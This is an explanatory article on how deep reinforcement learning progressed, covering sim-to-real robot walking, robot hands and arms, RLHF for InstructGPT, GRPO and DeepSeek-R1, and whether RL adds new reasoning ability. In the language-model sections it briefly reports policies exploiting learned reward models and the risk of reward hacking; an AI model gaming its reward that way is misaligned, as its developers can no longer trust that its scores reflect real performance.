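By the end of 2025, something similar existed, mostly because of pre-training on human data. SIMA Team contrast their agent's ability to handle new games with the brittleness of early agents that learned from scratch. SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its starting model, its data and its training, so we can't tell from the improvement how much RL contributed. But the broad knowledge that let SIMA 2 recognise a campfire or read an unfamiliar menu came from Gemini, before any RL in games.

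Pre-training on text and images was not enough, though. Without training on gameplay, a small version of Gemini completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the team's training games, and a larger version completed 7.0%. SIMA 2 needed recordings of people playing to turn what Gemini had learned in pre-training into useful keyboard and mouse actions.

This result fits the views of both Irpan and Kurenkov. Irpan had listed transfer, good priors and RL as a fine-tuning step among the ways forward, and Kurenkov had argued against starting from nothing. The result is weaker support for the original hope that RL on a wide range of games would produce general skills. XLand came closest to that, but only within its own family of games. Researchers have since built robot controllers on similar pre-trained models. Whether RL on language models carries over from one task to another is a separate question. For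 games, the starting point is still much less dependable than ImageNet was for vision. SIMA 2 could attempt an unfamiliar game straight away, but it failed at nearly half of the kinds of task it tried in Minecraft.

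## Does deep reinforcement learning now work on robots and other machines?

In 2018, robots were among the hardest applications of deep RL. Irpan estimated that DeepMind's simulated runners had needed 6,400 hours of processor time, while a planning program had controlled similar bodies in near real time. Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of walking robots, mostly used classical control, in which engineers write down a machine's equations of motion and a computer solves for the best forces.

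In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) called real robotic tasks "exceptionally difficult" for deep RL because it needed so much practice and was sensitive to hyperparameters. Trying many settings is easy in simulation, but on a legged robot each failed run can damage the machine. They still taught Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk by having it practise on the real hardware. Most later progress in walking came from practice in simulators.

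### From the simulator to the robot

Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a physical machine. This makes it easy to give the policy a lot of practice, but the policy may rely on details the simulator gets wrong. Researchers have found several ways to deal with this, and often combine them.

One is to make the simulator more accurate where it matters most. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Standard physics describes its rigid legs well, but not its motors, which drive the joints through springs and respond with delays. The team recorded less than four minutes of leg movement and trained a small network to predict the torque each motor would produce. The average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 when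 they assumed perfect motors. They then added the network to the simulator.

This step was essential. When the team trained policies with perfect simulated motors instead, the real robot could not take a single step without falling. The same happened when they used motor equations they had spent more than a week tuning by hand.

Another method, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's properties during training because the simulator will be inaccurate. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a 12-kilogram robot with loads of up to 6 kilograms, friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, and motors between 90% and 110% of normal strength. A policy that copes with this whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot if the real values fall within it. The drawback is that a policy that has to be safe on both ice and rubber may walk more cautiously than necessary on either.

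A policy can avoid some of this caution if it has information about the ground. The simulator can provide the ground's exact friction and shape, while a real robot has only its sensors. Researchers therefore train two policies. The teacher learns by RL with access to all the information hidden from the real robot. The student then learns to imitate the teacher by supervised learning, using only the noisy and incomplete measurements that the robot will have.

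Kumar's team used a variation on this idea. Their walking policy received eight numbers summarising 17 properties of the robot and the ground. A second network learned to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of movement. It can do this because carrying a load or slipping makes a leg move differently from how the policy commanded. On the physical robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy chooses actions a hundred times a second. The robot adapts in under a second, but it isn't learning in the usual sense, because the weights of both networks stay fixed.

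An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of data from each new setting, and a robot on rough ground might fall and break while collecting it. The researchers also trained one policy directly on the recent history of movements, without the hidden information, but the robot walked badly even in simulation.

### A month of walking in 20 minutes

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how far simulation can speed up practice. They ran 4,096 copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics chip. Each copy acted 50 times per simulated second. PPO updated the policy after every 24 steps, or just under half a second of walking, and made 1,500 updates in all. The total experience was:

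4,096 robots × 24 steps × 1,500 updates ≈ 147 million steps

At 50 steps per second, that is 34 days of walking. Training took less than 20 minutes, so the simulated robots together collected experience about 2,500 times faster than one real robot could have. Each one walked for only 12 minutes.

The simulated robots started on easy ground. Any robot that crossed its patch moved to a harder one, with step heights increasing from 5 to 20 centimetres, and any that fell well short went back to an easier one. The simulator also varied the friction, added noise to the measurements, and pushed each robot every ten seconds. The resulting policy climbed stairs on the real ANYmal, but the team limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second because the robot's map of the ground was less accurate than the simulated one. They also had to adjust the reward to stop odd behaviour such as dragging a leg.

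Earlier policies for rough ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train. The time saved came almost entirely from faster computing, not better sample efficiency. In 2019 Hwangbo's team had used about 250 million steps, the same order of magnitude, to train simpler skills over four hours. For walking, faster simulation made the amount of experience needed matter much less, though Irpan had doubted that hardware would fix everything.

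### Legged robots against classical control

Hwangbo and colleagues compared their policy with the best existing controller for ANYmal, which engineers had designed from a simplified model of the robot's motion. When both followed the same changing speed commands, the learned policy was off by 0.143 metres per second on average and the designed controller by 0.231. The learned policy also used less power, 78 watts against 97. A second policy raised the robot's top speed from 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second. A third got it back on its feet from all nine positions the team tried, including one almost upside down.

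This answers one of Irpan's complaints, because the comparison is with the best available alternative on real hardware. But it covers only one robot. Hwangbo's team noted that other four-legged robots had already run at 5 metres per second or more, but those machines were built for speed.

The result also answers Irpan's question about why anyone would train a policy when planning with a physics model works so well. Hwangbo's team also used a physics model, but before the robot started walking. Their finished policy took 25 millionths of a second to choose an action, whereas a planner has to calculate while the robot moves. The planner in Irpan's example also relied on a perfect model, which a real robot doesn't have.

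The 2019 walking policies were for flat ground. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes a policy that let ANYmal walk over rough ground and unstable debris without vision. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), this policy was the first for a four-legged robot to use the teacher-student method, and it outperformed conventional controllers on such terrain.

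Miki, Lee and colleagues added vision in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022). Depth sensors misread snow, tall grass and reflections, so the student policy learned when to use its map of the ground and when to rely on sensing through its legs. The new policy walked twice as fast as the blind one and climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the blind one began to fail at 20. ANYmal completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in Switzerland in 78 minutes without falling, compared with the 76 minutes suggested for people. It stopped only for a battery change and a loose shoe. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes a later system that chose between several learned skills and climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high.

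Cheaper robots also did well. Kumar's robot, trained only in simulation, succeeded in every trial on sand, mud and tall grass, in 80% of trials on piles of cement or pebbles, and in 70% of trials walking down steps on a hiking trail. Its training had included no stairs or sinking ground.

Boston Dynamics, which Irpan had used as his example of classical control, now uses RL as well. In 2024 it described how Spot, the four-legged robot it sells to industry, combines a network trained by RL with the company's existing predictive controller. In 2025 it showed its humanoid, Atlas, running, crawling and doing cartwheels using policies trained by RL on recorded human movements.

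### Humanoids that outrun people

Humanoid robots improved very quickly between 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, Beijing held a half-marathon for them alongside one for people. Only six teams finished, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), and operators had to guide most of the robots throughout. The fastest took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

A year later, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, finding its own way round the course. *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026) gives the human record as 57 minutes and 20 seconds. A remote-controlled robot finished sooner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the rules favoured robots that steered themselves. About 40% of the entrants did so.

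Forecasters surveyed in 2016 expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest runners over 5 kilometres of city streets in early 2028. At its average pace, the winning robot would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, which no person has done, so robots reached the required speed almost two years early. The race differed from the one in the survey because it was longer and barriers separated the robots from the human runners. The winner also hit a barricade and fell near the end, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A humanoid robot just beat the human world record*.

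Robots soon ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, too. At a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026, one finished in 9.39 seconds, compared with Bolt's 9.58, then lost its balance and crashed, as Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports. Four days later another robot won the final in 8.64 seconds, while the best time a year before had been over 12 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026).

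RL deserves only part of the credit. In WYSU's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026), an engineer at Honor emphasises the robot's 95-centimetre legs and liquid cooling. The evidence of RL is clearer for Tien Kung Omni, which won a 400-metre race for smaller robots while holding its hands near its face. Its makers had designed a humanlike arm swing, but they say in Global Times's *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that the robot settled on this posture while training for reward in simulation. The posture puts less load on the shoulder joints, which would otherwise overheat.

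Running fast on a prepared course is also very different from doing useful work. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Atlas was only about to start field tests at a semiconductor factory.

### The hand and the cube

In 2019 OpenAI tried sim-to-real transfer on a much harder problem, training a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube.

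The team could not simulate the cube accurately, so they relied on domain randomisation. Their program began with a single simulated environment and widened the range of friction, sizes and other properties as the policy improved. This meant they did not have to choose the ranges by hand, and the policy could start with an easy version of the task. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) gives the results of ten attempts with each policy. A full scramble took 26 quarter-turns of a face, the most any cube can require, and half a scramble took 15.

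| Randomisation | How the hand sensed the cube's faces | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand, two weeks' training | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks' training | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, longest training | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, longest training | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

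The 20% figure represents two successes in ten attempts. Most cubes need fewer than 26 turns, so the hand would do better on a typical cube. It also kept working when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which had occurred in training.

A simpler test, turning a block to a series of positions, gives better evidence about randomisation. Two policies were trained for the same time, one with hand-chosen randomisation ranges and the other with automatic ranges. In simulation they averaged about 42 and 40 successful turns in a row, respectively, but on the real hand they averaged 2.7 and 13.3. A good score in simulation was therefore a poor guide to whether a policy would transfer.

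The same test showed that such a system could be fragile. A block-turning policy from the team's earlier work had averaged 18.8 turns, but when the team reran the same policy, it averaged 4.0, presumably because the hardware and software around it had changed. ANYmal's policies, by contrast, kept working through more than three months of heavy use, even after the robot's team fitted a motor whose spring was three times as stiff.

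### Learning on the machine itself

The alternative is to practise on the real machine, which removes the mismatch with the simulator but limits how much experience the robot can gather. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a four-legged robot learned to walk with a model-free method and no simulator in 20 minutes, which is short enough to be practical. Rudin's policy had used 34 days of simulated experience, but it could also climb stairs and cross obstacles, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

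Robot arms started from a similar position to legged robots. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) reported in *How to train your robot with deep reinforcement learning* that simple tasks such as opening a door or stacking toy bricks took two to four hours of practice. In one comparison, a model-free method needed just over two hours to stack the bricks, while a method that fitted simple models of the motion needed about ten minutes. This supports Recht's case for fitting a model, though the advantage shrank on tasks with many starting positions, because the model-based method had to learn each one separately.

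The most impressive results on single tasks came when people helped with training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms. An operator first demonstrates a task 20 to 30 times. The arm then practises on its own, and the operator takes over with a hand-held controller when it goes wrong. A separate network uses camera images to detect when the task is complete, and the arm gets a reward only then. The demonstrations show the arm how to reach this sparse reward, and they supply half the data in every update.

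After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the arms succeeded almost every time at tasks such as installing parts on a computer motherboard, assembling shelves, and fitting a timing belt with two arms. They could also knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. On almost all the tasks, they worked faster than a person controlling the same arms.

The human help explains only part of this, because policies that only imitated the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often and took 1.8 times as long to complete a task. RL therefore improved a lot on what the operator had shown. But the system used more than the pure RL that Kurenkov had criticised. Besides the demonstrations and corrections, it started with an image network trained on ImageNet, and a conventional controller limited the arm's forces so that random exploration would not break anything.

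Each policy also learned only one task, so someone who wanted an arm to do ten jobs would have to demonstrate, supervise and train ten times. Researchers were still trying to reduce this work in 2026. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, describes a method for making better use of each human correction, but it too begins with 20 demonstrations per task.

### RL on top of pre-trained robot models

Developers can now fine-tune a vision-language-action model instead of starting each task from scratch. This is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train it in the same order as SIMA 2, with RL last, but it imitates thousands of hours of recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

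Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, announced a model of this kind in November 2025. The robot learned first from demonstrations, then from its own attempts and from human corrections. A second network estimated how close each attempt was to success, and the training used those estimates to identify which actions had helped. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. In separate demonstrations, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

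These tasks are longer and more varied than HIL-SERL's. The model could already roughly do them, so RL could be used mainly to make it faster and better at recovering from mistakes. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several other methods that fine-tune such models with human help. It criticises them for using RL to learn a whole task at once, including the easy part of moving towards an object, and for not dealing explicitly with changes in what the robot sees.

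### Racing drones, hot plasma and cold water

Irpan found only two practical uses of deep RL in 2018, and deployments were still rare three years later. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2021) reported that most proposed systems had not yet been proven in real use. Researchers had devised remedies for most of the known difficulties, but had usually tested them in simulation and on one difficulty at a time.

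Some of the best-known successes outside robotics laboratories were controllers for other machines:

- **Balloons.** In 2020 researchers from Google and Loon, a sister company, used RL to keep high-altitude balloons near a target by moving them up and down between winds. It beat the existing controller in a 39-day test over the Pacific. Loon closed the following year for commercial reasons.
- **Fusion.** In 2022 DeepMind and a Swiss plasma laboratory trained a policy in simulation that then controlled the magnetic coils of a real fusion reactor. It held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets.
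- **Cooling.** Also in 2022, DeepMind and Google reported trials in which RL reduced the energy used for cooling by about 9% at one commercial site and 13% at another.
- **Drone racing.** In 2023 a drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, using only its own camera and motion sensors. Its developers had trained it in simulation and corrected the simulator with data from real flights.

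These are real results on physical machines, and two of them improved on controllers in commercial use. They mostly fit Irpan's list of helpful conditions. Balloons, plasma and drones all have good simulators, and the designers could measure success by things such as distance, shape or lap time. Swift raced on a single known track and could not recover from a crash as a human pilot sometimes can. Irpan's remark that practical uses were hard to find is out of date, but his account of where deep RL works has held up.

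### Why walking came before handling objects

The 2016 forecasters expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022 and to outrun people only in 2028. Walking and running came first instead, and the methods described above may explain why.

Part of the reason is that a walking robot touches the world mainly with its feet, and only briefly. The simulator needs only a rough model of the ground, because a small error makes the robot wobble and the next step can correct it. A hand holding a cube touches it at many points at once, and a small error in the simulated friction can make the hand drop it. Cloth, cables and other soft things are even harder to simulate. The need for precise contact also limits domain randomisation, because the caution it produces, which only slows a walking robot, may stop an arm from pushing a plug into a socket at all.

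Rewards are also easier to calculate for walking. Most of Rudin's reward depended on the robot's speed, joint movements and collisions, which a simulator computes exactly. An arm's reward depends on the state of other objects. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, if an arm learns from camera images, its success must also be detected from images, which may require a separate vision system. HIL-SERL trained a new success detector for every task. Badly written rewards caused problems for walking too, but engineers could reuse a good one. Rudin's team used the same reward for two versions of ANYmal and needed only modest changes for other robots.

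The last difference is that walking involves less variety than handling objects. A walking robot always controls the same body, and a few numbers, such as slope and friction, describe much of what changes around it. Kumar's robot could work out the important ones in half a second. So few numbers can't describe everything in a kitchen. Ibarz and colleagues found that arms trained from images could generally handle only the objects they had practised with, so later developers turned to models pre-trained on large amounts of human data.

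### Whether the need for data still holds robots back

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that robots are not already doing all kinds of useful work because they learn inefficiently. He pointed out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours. Robots still cannot carry out complex, open-ended tasks, even though developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations.

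The remote-control example is useful because it separates the robot's body from its controller. If a robot can clear a table when a person steers it, its motors and fingers are good enough for that job, and what it lacks is a policy. The example is less useful for measuring how fast people learn, because the operator, like the players in Dubey's video games, already knows most of what matters and has to learn only the controls. Patel addresses this objection for driving, estimating that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data as a teenager, even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training.

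His claim does not fit walking, where policies need at least as much data but a simulator can supply a month of it in 20 minutes. It also does not fit a factory arm that repeats one job, since HIL-SERL needed only a couple of hours of practice. In both cases the robot can learn in a reasonable time without learning as efficiently as a person.

The claim is much stronger for a robot that has to do many different jobs in places it has never seen. The developer must either repeat the two hours for each new task or collect enough data in advance to cover nearly everything. Pre-training has reduced that problem, but neither it nor simulation has removed it. Most of the millions of hours Patel mentions are demonstrations for robots to imitate, so the data shortage affects imitation at least as much as RL.

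Patel argues that inefficient learning may still be affordable for office work, because a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of uses. The same reasoning applies to robots, because a developer can copy a finished policy to every machine of the same type. A warehouse company with a thousand identical packing stations could recover the cost of a lot of practice. A household robot would gain less from copying, because kitchens differ from home to home.

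## How did reinforcement learning come to work on language models?

Irpan suggested nine ways forward, one of which was to use RL only for fine-tuning, after a faster method had done the early learning. Language models are the largest success of that approach. Pre-training gives a model a lot of knowledge without rewards, and RL then changes which of its possible answers it tends to give.

In RL terms, the language model is a policy. The situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, each action is the next token, and an episode is usually one complete answer. Training it from random weights would be hopeless, because a model choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ episodes. A pre-trained model may get the answer right within its first few attempts, so there are correct answers to reward from the start.

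### A reward learned from comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. The language model then learns by RL, with the reward model's score as its reward.

Much of the early work used simulated robots and Atari games instead of text. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The reward model gave each clip a score r, and the team trained it so that the scores predicted people's choices:

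probability that a person prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ]

A clip that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a clip that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The agent trained on these scores while people continued to compare new clips, so the reward model kept up with the agent's changing behaviour.

On a set of standard simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by RL on the true reward. Atari was harder, and although agents given 5,500 comparisons made substantial progress in most of the seven games, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level of Qbert. The method was most useful for tasks that had no reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

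People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, so the method reduced human effort, but not the amount of practice the agents needed. Irpan noted that the learned reward was sometimes easier to learn from than the hand-written one. In the driving game Enduro, for example, people favoured clips in which the car was getting closer to overtaking, so the agent received a shaped reward for progress towards overtaking, which the game's own score did not provide.

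### From summaries to InstructGPT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the same idea to pre-trained language models. People preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries, but not to a copy of the original text's first three sentences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a large set of comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Their summaries beat both the human reference summaries and those of much larger models trained only by supervised learning.

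OpenAI then extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a pre-trained model with 175 billion weights in its largest version. They turned it into InstructGPT as follows:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
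2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion weights on these comparisons, using the same kind of formula as Christiano's team.
3. On 31,000 prompts from customers, the team used PPO to train the model from the first step to earn higher scores from the reward model.

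In the third step, the policy π maximises:

expected value of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

x is the prompt, y is the answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π₀ is the model as it was after the first step, and β is a number the designer chooses. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from π₀. An answer loses nothing if its probability has not changed, and 2.3β points if RL has made it ten times as likely. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

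Even with the penalty, the model got worse at some other tasks, including reading comprehension and translation. The team therefore added a third term that rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pre-training text well, and this reversed most of the decline.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion weights to the largest GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT could still accept an absurd premise. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

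RL accounts for only part of the improvement, because the imitation step had already produced a clear gain before PPO added to it. But RL used only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at a million billion operations per second.

The reward came from the judgements of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group who supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much, so the model had learned more than the tastes of the contractors who trained it. However, both groups came from the same hiring companies, so their similar ratings are weak evidence about what everyone else would prefer.

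### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can score the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer typically gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution to a maths problem or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise.

Many developers combine RLVR with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the policy-gradient method that appeared earlier in the comparison with evolution strategies. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. Answer i gets an advantage of:

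Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrected in a correct answer becomes more likely too.

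If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to rare successes and rare failures. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this bias as one of GRPO's trade-offs.

If all eight answers fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, give the chance that a group of G answers contains both a success and a failure, when the model solves the problem with probability p:

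1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With eight answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 90% for a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, but only 8% for one that it solves once in a hundred attempts. RLVR therefore has the same difficulty as the agent facing the combination lock. It works on language models because pre-training has already raised their chance of success well above zero for many useful problems.

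GRPO also keeps each update small. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The algorithm maximises the average over the group of:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · drift

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a correct answer's probability further once the answer has become 20% more likely, or to lower a wrong answer's probability further once it has become 20% less likely. The last term is a drift penalty like InstructGPT's.

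PPO, as InstructGPT used it, needs a value network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This network is often as large as the language model. Predicting the reward is also very hard when the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, because a later passage may overturn an earlier one. GRPO doesn't use a value network, but it has to sample many more answers per question. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers invented GRPO, compared the two methods on maths problems with a 16-billion-weight model. PPO did much worse at a common default setting, but it nearly caught up when the researchers changed the setting so that it relied on actual rewards instead of the value network's later predictions.

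### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied RLVR to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The first experiment, R1-Zero, began with GRPO, without giving the model any worked solutions to imitate. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It received one reward for a correct result and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. The researchers avoided learned reward models here because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

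Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and the researchers took the most common answer. The model also wrote much longer answers. It checked its work and tried other approaches more often, although the researchers did not specifically reward either. Some of the improvement came in a jump after 8,200 steps, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer.

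R1-Zero's training was not pure RL in Kurenkov's sense, although DeepSeek calls it "pure reinforcement learning". The model could already solve nearly a sixth of the AIME problems before RL began, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its pre-training text contained a large amount of mathematics, code and written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, pre-training let the model produce plausible solutions, and RL picked out and strengthened the good ones.

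R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. For the finished product, R1, DeepSeek alternated between supervised learning and RL:

1. The model imitated a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It trained by RL on checkable problems, with a small extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It imitated a larger set of examples, including its own best answers and material on other subjects. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, puts this set at about 800,000 examples.
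4. It trained by RL again, on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests. A learned reward for the general requests came in only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more training on it risked reward hacking.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and outperformed 96% of human competitors on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. These results were about level with those of OpenAI's o1, another model trained by RL to reason at length before answering. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names large-scale RLVR as the key driver of these models' advance. By September 2026, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) described RL as a routine stage in training language models.

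### New ability or greater reliability?

A model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% has become more useful, but researchers disagree about whether RL teaches it to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

One way to investigate this is to measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For example, if a test has two problems and the base model (the model before RL) solves each in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99% because 256 attempts almost always include a success. If RL then raises the chance on one problem to 80% and lowers it to zero on the other, the model is right far more often on a single attempt, so pass@1 rises to 40%, but it can solve only one of the two problems, so pass@256 falls to 50%.

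Yue's team found this pattern repeatedly when they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL versions were better at a single attempt, in one case by nearly 30%, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

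A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and more attempts mean more lucky guesses. The researchers therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest grade-school maths problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck, gave the same result. In their correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, the base models often wrote at length and checked earlier steps, so this habit did not have to come from RL.

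Yue and colleagues conclude that the RLVR they tested gave models no abilities beyond those of the base model, and often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could teach new ways of solving problems. They also compared six RL algorithms, all of which left a wide gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. By this measure, RL had not made the model reliable at everything the base model could sometimes do.

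Du and colleagues found 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before RL if it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

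The base model already solved these problems in nearly a quarter of its attempts (first column), often enough to give GRPO successes to reinforce. The result shows what RL did for a very small model on easy problems with modest training, but it is weak evidence about how RL would do on problems that the base model almost never solves.

The same researchers also examined the internal activity of a related model of the same size and found that short RL training had mainly strengthened patterns linked to layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. When they added the strengthened patterns directly to the pre-RL model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% that RL had achieved. The share that were correct in any format changed much less. Much of the early gain therefore came from presenting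 answers in a form that the checking program could read.

Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. A rise in single-attempt accuracy does not by itself show that the model could solve problems it could not solve before. As evidence that RL can do this, Du's team cites *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, which reported that prolonged RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

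### Getting past the problems that always fail

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues published a curriculum that targets problems for which every answer in a group fails. They first sample 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model rarely or never solves. They then fine-tune the model on between 20 and 43 solutions from a teacher model per round, and run GRPO on a range of problems chosen for their difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models and three maths tests was 9.8 percentage points above the base models', compared with 0.5 points below for ordinary RLVR.

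The curriculum versions solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts. They also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved in total.

However, the new solutions may have come from the teacher. Cai's team compares the full curriculum with the base model and with ordinary RLVR, so its main results do not show how much the teacher's examples would have achieved without RL. If the examples were essential, the experiment would fit Yue's finding that distillation can add what RLVR does not, but it would still show that RL can build on very few examples.

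The starting scores are also suspiciously low. All five models had 7 or 8 billion weights, and none got more than 3.3% on either year's AIME at the first attempt. One had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, yet it scored 0% on AIME 2024. The test conditions probably held the models back, perhaps by limiting the length of answers, and part of the gain may come from adapting to those conditions.

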